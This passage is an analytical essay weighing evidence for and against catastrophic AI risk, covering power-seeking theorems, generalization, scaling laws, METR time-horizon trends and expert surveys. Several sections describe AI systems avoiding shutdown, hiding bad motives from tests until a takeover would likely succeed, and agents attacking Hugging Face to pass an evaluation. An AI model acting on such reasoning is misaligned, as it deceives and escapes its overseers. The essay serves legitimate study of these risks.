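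Guerzhoy shows that, if this step were allowed, the same proof would rule out learning tasks that are known to be possible. Someone could replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet and "prove" that no network can learn to classify them, although networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level, which is trivial. In his view, the proof establishes only that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known that since the 1980s, and encryption depends on such functions.

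Language models give another reason to doubt that the theorem applies. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard of slightly beating chance. But language models pick plausible next words far more often than random guessing would, so for written text that claim contradicts an established finding. They could reply that text is only a small part of human behaviour and that the failures will appear in more complex situations. That may be true, but it is a forecast that the theorem does not prove.

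A defender could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour includes functions that are too hard to learn, such as encryption, which people can carry out with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the data would usually include people's intermediate steps, which could make learning much easier, or that code for the procedure probably already exists. If the data left out a secret key, prediction would be impossible, but he argues that we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that. He does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence can be learned.

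The exchange has continued, but positions have not changed much. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original article. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds that intractability arguments rely on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. He also argues that physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, so if producing such beings is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument counts against the view that no physical process could feasibly create a mind. It counts less against van Rooij and colleagues' narrower claim, because evolution had billions of years and did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

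Van Rooij and Guest still hold that systems built in months or years can't have people's general abilities. A Radboud University notice about one of their later papers compares AI models with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison suits cognitive science, because cognitive scientists want explanations, but a dangerous AI would only need to predict and plan well.

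Even a sound proof would not directly apply to the risk argument, which requires an AI that outperforms people at important tasks. Dr Ingenia's task is to build one that matches human behaviour. A program that plays Go better than any person fails at this task if it chooses moves no person would make. Van Rooij and colleagues would probably answer that general abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving involve the same unlimited range of situations. That is plausible, but success in their theorem means only resembling people.

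Intractability results also set no limit on problems of a particular size. Perfect play in chess on ever-larger boards provably takes exponential time, even if P = NP. But computers have beaten world champions on the ordinary board since 1997, because winning only requires playing better than the opponent. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that arguments that complexity will keep AI weak leave out additional computing power and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. An AI in conflict with people would face the same hard problems they do, and would only need better approximate solutions than theirs.

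### A theorem in favour of power-seeking

Supporters of the risk argument have had their own theorem since 2021, when Alex Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The theorem seemed to give a mathematical basis for premise 3, that a capable system with the wrong motives would seek power and resist correction.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in one of two rooms. The three outcomes carry rewards of 1, 5 and 9 in some order. "Off" has the 9 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, a robot that maximises its reward stays on, because one of the rooms is worth more. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, it would stay on in 99 percent of the possible orders.

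The theorem extends this to any finite environment with a suitable symmetry. Roughly, if the outcomes left after closing an option correspond to only some of those available when it stays open, then for most ways of assigning reward, the best policy for a sufficiently patient agent keeps the option open. "Power" here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A switched-off agent can achieve almost nothing, so avoiding shutdown usually counts as keeping power.

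Patience makes a large difference. Suppose the robot values a reward half as much for each step it has to wait, and reaching a room takes one step longer than switching off. Staying on is then worth half of the better room's reward. If switching off gives a reward of 5 and the better room gives 9, the robot compares 5 with 4.5 and switches itself off. It now stays on in only two of the six orders.

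The theorem also counts reward assignments without estimating how likely each one is. Developers who want a robot to switch off after its work will give "off" the highest reward. Suppose their training makes each of the two orders that favour "off" ten times as likely as each of the other four. Then the chance that a patient robot switches itself off is 20 in 24, or about 83 percent, although most of the possible orders still favour staying on. Supporters can get a forecast from the theorem only if they assume that training produces each kind of goal roughly as often as it occurs among the possible goals. Belrose and Pope attacked the same assumption in the counting argument.

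Turner came to agree with the critics of his result. He wrote in 2024 that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and he called the 2021 paper an irrelevant counting argument. He said the same of a sequel that replaced perfect maximisers with a broader class of decision-makers. His main objection is that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each experience changes a network's parameters. The trained network need not have reward as its goal or choose the actions that would maximise it. A theorem about the best policies for a reward function therefore may not describe the policies that training finds.

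This objection is strong against using the theorem to predict how lightly trained chatbots will behave. It is weaker for systems that search through possible plans and select the best. One critic of Turner's essay cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves, but Turner denied that even AlphaZero pursues reward in the relevant sense. However, his essay excluded training meant to make an AI agentic. When a reader asked about long reinforcement learning on many varied tasks, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea because it might well produce broad agency.

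The theorem is most useful to someone who already accepts that a system plans well and has long-range goals unrelated to what people want, because it then supports the claim that staying switched on would serve most such goals. It doesn't establish that the system would fight people to stay on, since the robot in the example has no opponents and loses nothing by staying on.

### What learning theory guarantees when conditions change

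Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues asked in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) what can be guaranteed when new data do not come from the same source as the training data. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, and leaving out a correction for limited data, their bound is:

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + D + λ

D measures how different the new conditions are from the old ones. Any two models of the kind being trained disagree at some rate in the old conditions and at some rate in the new ones, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the lowest total error that a single model of that kind could achieve across both sets of conditions. If D and λ are small, a model that did well in training is guaranteed to do well in use.

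CoinRun shows how easily the guarantee can disappear, if we treat the agent's choice of where to run as the answer to a yes-or-no question. "Run right" and "get the coin" gave the same answer in all the original training levels. Suppose they give different answers in 90 percent of the new levels. Then D is at least 0.9. The agent's training error was zero, and λ is also zero because "get the coin" is correct in every level. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 90 percent or more in the new levels.

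Langosco and colleagues also tried putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels. The two rules then disagree in 1.8 percent of all training levels, so D is still at least 0.88. The guarantee barely improves, but the real agent improved a great deal. The bound covers the worst model that fits the training data, and networks usually learn a better one. A missing guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a trained system will fail.

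Another 2010 result, by Ben-David and different co-authors, shows that these assumptions are hard to avoid. Even if the correct answer to each input never changes, training data and unlabelled examples from the new setting are not enough to guarantee success unless the inputs are similar in both settings and some single model does well in both. Developers can estimate how similar the inputs are if they have examples from the new setting, but to measure λ they also need the correct answers there. They would have to rely on simulations for situations in which an AI could really defeat them.

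## How far do machine-learning findings hold for larger and different systems?

Theory does not guarantee that a finding about today's models will hold for very different ones, so the case for extrapolating depends on how well earlier findings have held as models changed. If nearly all of them had held through every change in size and training method, a forecast that conflicted with current findings would come close to contradicting the field, even if it concerned systems nobody had built. If many had failed, current findings would be a much weaker objection to the risk argument.

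### Steinhardt's case for both surprise and continuity

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt addresses this question in a 2022 series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*. He contrasts an "Engineering" approach to AI safety, in which people start from existing systems and expect their present problems to grow, with a "Philosophy" approach, in which people start from the limit of very advanced systems and rely on thought experiments. Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side and came to think that each camp underrates the other's evidence.

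The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of phenomenon. For example, a motorway might easily carry 10,000 cars in 15 minutes, while 20,000 would cause a jam lasting over an hour. One of Steinhardt's examples from machine learning is few-shot learning, in which GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had not trained it to do that. Another is "grokking", in which networks learning small mathematical problems fitted all their training data within 1,000 steps but got almost nothing right on test data. Someone who stopped at 10,000 steps would have accurately reported that the network had only memorised, but at around 100,000 steps test accuracy suddenly rose, and by a million it was nearly perfect.

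Steinhardt concludes that predicting AI by following trends undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break. He admits that his four main examples are a small sample, possibly chosen with some bias.

He therefore recommends using several "anchors", or classes of comparison. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* starts with current models and humans, then adds ideal optimisers, asking what a system would do if it pursued its objective perfectly. One of its thought experiments bears on Barnett and colleagues' argument that gradient descent shapes motives more tightly than evolution did. In it, future agents work for long periods and learn mostly from what they encounter in use, not from further training. Their behaviour might then depend less on gradient descent and more on whatever drives they already had. The change could be sudden, because learning in use is much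 faster than gradient descent. Gradient descent would still have set every parameter, but it would have had less control over what the agents learned afterwards.

Steinhardt also thinks thought experiments often get details wrong. In early ones, a single AI was far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. In later ones, AI systems had neat "goals" that he doubts will match anything in a real network.

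Steinhardt's *Anchor weights for ML* gives current models, complex systems (such as brains and economies) and thought experiments weights in the ratio 4:3:2. He considers a 5:1 ratio between current models and thought experiments indefensible in either direction. If current models suggest a 5 percent chance of some failure and a thought experiment suggests 80 percent, his 2:1 weighting of the two gives 30 percent. A 5:1 ratio gives 17.5 percent if it favors current models and 67.5 percent if it favors the thought experiment. He does not derive the weights, and a commenter objected that they should depend on the question. That seems right, since a model's test scores are better evidence about next year's test scores than about what it would do with an opportunity to seize power.

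His largest disagreement with the Philosophy camp is that, in his words, "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far". He gives three examples from deep learning:

- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as Steinhardt knew in 2022, they still affected every neural network. The main partial remedy, training on such inputs, had also stayed the same.
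- From about 2016, researchers found that pretrained models needed less data to learn a new task, and that more pretraining reduced the amount further. Taken to its extreme, this trend implied that models would eventually learn from a handful of examples, and they did.
- Where training data leave a network's behaviour open, Steinhardt expects it to choose from a small set of sensible options. A model trained on American photographs might ignore the text on a French street sign or read it as a similar American one. On a scale from random behaviour (0) to exactly what developers intended (10), he puts networks at about 8.

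The third is a prediction, as Steinhardt acknowledges, so it can't count as a finding that has already lasted. The second also shows that whether a result looks like a break or a continuation depends on how it is described. Steinhardt uses few-shot learning as an example both of an ability that nobody planned and of a trend that continued. Both descriptions are fair, but the continuity was easier to see afterwards.

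If he is right about the third, "do what people want" and "fool people" are two of only a few natural rules a model might learn, and a little information would be enough to pick the right one. The CoinRun result, in which moving the coin in 2 percent of levels largely corrected the agent, fits this well. But examining a model's outputs can't provide that information if both rules produce the same outputs whenever people are checking. Steinhardt hopes that tools for examining a network's internal workings will provide it.

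### What bacteria could reveal about people

Machine learning has a short history, so Steinhardt also looks to biology. In the mid-twentieth century, the phage group, whose members helped found molecular biology, studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some biologists doubted that anything so simple could reveal much about complex organisms. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod's studies of how the single-celled bacterium *E. coli* switches genes on and off also revealed principles that apply to people, who have about 30 trillion cells.

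Steinhardt anticipates the objection that all living things share ancestors and neural networks do not. He answers that the value of studying viruses was far from obvious beforehand, and that even with shared ancestry, not every finding carried over between organisms. For example, many bacteria have circular genomes, unlike humans.

One reader suggested imagining aliens who have never met the intelligent beings on Earth and study *E. coli* to learn about them. The aliens might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two and perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients. The phage group avoided such mistakes partly because biologists already knew a lot about humans. AI researchers are closer to the aliens' position of knowing little about the systems they want to draw conclusions about, a difficulty that Steel's comparison of mechanisms was meant to reduce.

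Despite the objection, the aliens would be right about DNA. In biology, findings about basic machinery carried over more often than findings about how the whole organism lived. If AI is similar, findings about how gradient descent responds to data should extend further than findings about how obedient a finished model is. Critics of the risk argument rely on both kinds, but they need a stronger assumption to apply the second kind to larger or different systems.

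Steinhardt proposed that his optimism would have objective support if researchers found important regularities within about five years and those regularities held through several abrupt changes in what models could do.

### Scaling laws and their revision

Scaling laws are the best candidates for such regularities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, review their history. In general form, a scaling law is

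L = a × C^(−k)

where L is the model's loss on held-out data, C is the computation developers spend on training, and a and k are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Early studies of images, speech and text found values of k between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.35, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 55 percent. At 0.07 it cuts the loss by only 15 percent, and halving the loss takes about 20,000 times the computation.

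Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that scaling laws held for language models, and the pattern continued as developers built much larger ones. Few findings in the field have held over so wide a range. A forecast that the loss would stop falling just beyond the largest existing model would have needed a good reason.

The advice researchers drew from the laws did not hold up as well. Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any extra computation on bigger models. Given ten times the computation, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used about 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about as much computation.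 The error in the older advice grows with the increase in computation. For a thousandfold increase, the older advice would make the model about 166 times larger, while the newer advice would make it about 32 times larger.

Hoffmann's team traced part of the difference to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for short and long runs. This seemed minor in the original experiments but became expensive when companies extrapolated from them.

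A scaling law that continues to hold for larger models is also a poor guide to rare behaviour, because it predicts the loss, which is an average. If a model behaves unexpectedly on one word in a million, and its loss on that word is higher by 10, its average loss rises by only 0.00001, too little to notice. The model could therefore follow its scaling law and still behave very badly in the rare situations that the risk argument is about.

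Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish this weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one, which holds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that experiments could refute the weak version but not the strong one, since its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when. The same criticism applies to a forecast that dangerous behaviour will emerge with scale if it doesn't specify the behaviour or the scale.

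### Abilities that appear suddenly, and tasks that get worse first

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many sudden jumps in performance come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. Steady improvement on individual digits can then look like a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, scores about 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent.

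Schaeffer's team found that jumps in GPT models' arithmetic performance largely disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the choice of measure can produce apparent jumps, but don't think this explains away every claimed case of emergence.

This result helps people forecast AI, because they can use a gradual measure to anticipate a sudden change. However, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A cyberattack with five necessary steps fails if any one of them fails, so steady improvement at each step could still take attackers from almost certain failure to frequent success within a few model generations. Developers would anticipate this change only if someone had been measuring the separate steps.

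Some trends have reversed as models grew larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, models had to judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, and the larger ones were more easily misled by whether it had paid off. When Wei and colleagues tested eleven of the contest's tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation as the contest's models, only four still showed a steady decline. Performance fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks. On the six that recovered, however, the fault grew over a wide range of sizes before it shrank, so the recoveries don't show that making a model larger reliably fixes its faults.

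### How far ahead can METR's trend predict?

METR maintains a widely discussed extrapolation in AI. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time.

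In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T days, after t days it is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the new estimates. The table starts from that figure and uses 207 days for the original seven-month doubling time.

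| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 18 hours | 62 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of five after one year and about 26 after two. At two years, the lower forecast is a week and a half of full-time human work, and the higher is about nine months. Both are based on the same measurements and differ only in how far back the fitted line begins.

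Growth has outpaced the slower trend so far. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, whereas a 207-day doubling time implied growth of 2.5 times. By March 2026, the slower trend implied a horizon of about 8 hours and the faster one about 14. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reported that software forecasts made a month earlier felt much too conservative.

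These figures are less precise than they look. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. A 20 percent cut delays the faster forecast by only about 29 days, although the correction also makes recent growth slightly less steep. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

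Outside critics go further. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people is small and biased. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves fit the data about equally well, and that the published horizons at 80 percent reliability are roughly ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. But it calculates that correcting this would move forecasts by at most about a year, because the correction lowers the whole curve without changing its slope.

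The faster trend may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the total. METR's data can't yet test this. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models complete most of its tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The slower trend reaches that limit within a year of Claude Opus 4.5, and the faster one within five months.

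A related forecast failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon of models working without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the full range is 8 minutes to an hour and that task suite is also close to saturation.

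Someone who predicted much faster progress in early 2025 than METR's trend implied would have been right, without contradicting any of METR's measurements. That is a good reason not to treat an established trend as a finding about the future. But these results concern what models can do, and they don't show that findings about motives are equally fragile. They matter to the risk argument mainly because the pace of progress affects how much time developers would have to notice a problem.

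### The gap between "before" and "after"

Researchers could check all but one of these extrapolations by building the next model and measuring it. The exception is the one across Yudkowsky and Soares's gap between "before" and "after" an AI could defeat its makers, because a failure after that point would leave nobody to learn from it. If the gap is as sharp as they claim, even an excellent record of findings carrying over to new models would come entirely from "before".

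Barnett and colleagues support their view that AI will pass through intermediate stages by imagining people who engineer their descendants to be more intelligent. After enough generations, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but earlier generations would be only somewhat more capable, and people could discover any problems then. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to dragons that people try to enslave. They say it would make little difference whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once mature they would act together. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether raising dragons slowly would make them safer, since dragons don't exist.

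Each analogy assumes what the other side disputes. The enhanced humans have no reason to hide their faults and so reveal them early, while the dragons have a reason to hide theirs and so wait. Gradual progress helps only if a system with bad motives acts on them, or otherwise reveals them, while people can still correct it.

A simple model shows how AI behaviour could change suddenly even if capability grew gradually. Suppose an AI would gain G by taking control and lose L by trying and failing, and that an attempt would succeed with probability p. Trying is worthwhile if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90 percent. If p rose over five generations from 10 percent to 30, 50, 70 and then 92 percent, developers would see good behaviour from the first four generations and then a takeover attempt that would probably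 succeed.

The iterative approach could still work if the model's assumptions are wrong. The model assumes that the AI judges its chances of success accurately and is patient enough to wait. If systems vary in their patience or misjudge their chances, some will try too early and fail, and developers will learn from those failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to wait for a safe moment, but they were trying to get a passing score rather than control. Agents that are copies of one AI model may also vary less than people do.

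Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that improvements in capability have usually combined well with existing alignment methods, and he expects this to continue. This is a reasonable extrapolation from several generations of models, but none of those models could have overpowered humanity. Steinhardt expects that some important failures are absent from all existing systems and may emerge too fast for developers to wait for them before acting. He also concedes that measurements would be useless against a deceptive AI much smarter than people. He thinks the task is to steer training away from producing such an AI, and that experiments on weaker systems can help.

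Some evidence could distinguish the two views before anyone reaches the gap. If the iterative view is right, faults should appear in mild forms first, and a correction developed on one generation should keep working on the next with little adjustment. Researchers could write down the expected rate of misbehaviour before testing each new model. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, behaviour should depend increasingly on whether a model believes that it is unobserved and could succeed. More capable models would then behave better in obvious tests but no better, or worse, in convincing simulations of a real opportunity. *Giving AIs safe motivations* suggests studying similar transitions on safe inputs, where a failure does no harm, but leaves open how much more researchers would need to know before trusting the result on dangerous ones.

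How much a clean result tells us depends on how often the test catches models that are hiding something. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is concealing bad motives, and uses a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest models. If the test catches 80 percent of concealing models, a clean result lowers the probability of concealment to about 17 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, the probability falls only to about 46 percent. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training models to hide a goal and asking independent testers to find it. They can't be sure that the rate will hold for a model much better at hiding, but they can check whether it falls as models improve.

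The pace of progress also determines how many chances developers will have to do this. Going from a 16-hour time horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about seven doublings. If each takes 207 days, that is about four years, and a company that releases a major model every four months would have 12 generations to study. At 89 days per doubling, it would take about 1.7 years, enough for five generations. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to overpower people, or whether time horizon is even the right measure.

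## Who counts as an expert on AI systems that do not yet exist?

Nobody can run an experiment on an AI capable of overpowering its developers, so a reader who wants to defer to experts on that subject has to decide whose guesses deserve weight. She also has to find out whether those people agree, because a claim can contradict expert opinion only if the experts share one.

### Karnofsky's "no field" argument

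In 2021, Karnofsky forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He gave it a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He said there was no consensus for or against these claims because no field of experts studied the question.

The forecast draws on machine learning, neuroscience, growth economics, history and philosophy, and no job or credential covers them all. Open Philanthropy therefore commissioned outside reviews of its reports on the separate parts. For example, economists reviewed the report on explosive economic growth, and machine-learning researchers reviewed the one on the cost of training a model as big as a human brain. Some reviewers disagreed significantly, but Karnofsky judged that none of their objections showed that a report contradicted a clear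 consensus.

Karnofsky particularly objected to relying only on AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. An oil company knows what it costs to extract oil, which a climate forecaster needs to know. But the forecast also depends on how the atmosphere responds and what governments do, and companies learn little about either from drilling. Oil and solar firms also have opposite financial interests in the answer, though Karnofsky's main point is that forecasting is a different activity from building. He doubted that the question suits an academic field, since it is more like predicting who will win an election than like political science.

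Karnofsky agreed that the discussion of AI risk was small, homogeneous and insular, but gave sceptics three reasons not to wait for a consensus like the one in climate science, where hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work. First, waiting could take too long. If greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently and climate science did not exist, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop. Second, experts rarely bother to refute an obscure hypothesis, so taking it seriously may be the best way to find its flaw. Third, someone who ignores every claim that lacks a consensus can never notice an important problem early.

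The last reason is incomplete, because someone who drops that rule will also be early to believe many false alarms. How much harm that does depends on how many such claims are false and how much work it takes to check them. All three are reasons to investigate the hypothesis and perhaps to take precautions, but none makes it more likely to be true. The second has since been partly tested. The risk argument became famous, and critics found flaws, including the one Belrose and Pope exposed in the counting argument. Those flaws weakened the case but did not refute it.

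### Is there a field now?

Much of what Karnofsky found missing now exists. METR evaluates new models and publishes trends. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments, regularly asks a standing panel of experts for dated predictions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews work on forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and lists the known biases of expert surveys.

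More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They largely agreed that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, and that risk management is improving but still insufficient. They disagreed about how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate. They agreed more about systems that people can examine than about systems that nobody has built.

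A 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence explains why the second kind of agreement may be slow to form. Scientists accept only certain kinds of evidence, which protects them from bias but takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. A randomised trial by METR suggested that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. The post still argues that a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards could form in time, since researchers have more to test with each new model.

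Karnofsky's description is out of date for AI capabilities and the behaviour of current models. It still mostly holds for whether a far more capable AI would have the wrong motives and act on them. People now work on that question full time, but astronomers became experts on eclipses by making many predictions and learning from the ones that failed, and nobody has had the chance to do that for far more capable AI.

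### What AI researchers say when asked

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey. AI Impacts carried it out in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and published it in September 2026. The team emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

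The best-known question is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous round, which involved 2,778 researchers and had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in the latest round answered 1 percent or less and a quarter 25 percent or more. MIRI's figure of above 90 percent and a figure of one in a thousand are both far outside the middle half of these answers.

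The question covers both extinction and a permanent loss of power, which people could survive. News headlines in January 2024 often left out the second outcome and reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this reporting.

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the researchers' combined answers put the chance at 50 percent.

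| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The writer Scott Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and came up with an answer on the spot. The dates also depend on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose how to turn these into curves and combine them.

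The low response rate is another concern. After an earlier round in which 15 percent replied, a commenter on AI Impacts' results argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. In the latest round, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 26 percent. A bias that large seems unlikely, because AI Impacts presented the survey as being about progress in AI, not risk. The team also checked the 2023 round and found that most groups had replied at similar rates.

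Selection can matter far more when people choose to attend an event about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a slightly adapted version of the extinction question.

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Some of those researchers are much more worried, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent but gives no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years without regulation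 or a coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak publicly and answered different questions, so their figures don't show what a typical company researcher believes.

Few researchers name extinction as their main worry unprompted. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent gave existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open question. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a similar survey, and the person who read most of the responses found the researchers' concerns more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. Even in AI Impacts' survey, more respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information (about 83 percent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent). These results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10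 percent chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

Surveys also differ widely in what they count as a "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years if business continued as usual. But a financial loss of over $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, was enough to count as catastrophic. Someone could therefore accept all these estimates and still reject the argument about misaligned AI.

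### Do the sceptics know the argument?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI about the reasons for their views on existential risk. Field had emailed 1,090 people, so the response rate was about 10 percent. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

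Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives towards control and self-preservation. But the clusters are loose. Field treats two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many respondents also held views from both sides. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

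In Field's survey, about 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the reasoning behind premise 3, that most goals would give an AI a reason to seek power. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. That weakens Gregory Lewis's case for deferring to specialists here, because researchers can't have found a flaw in an argument they have never come across.

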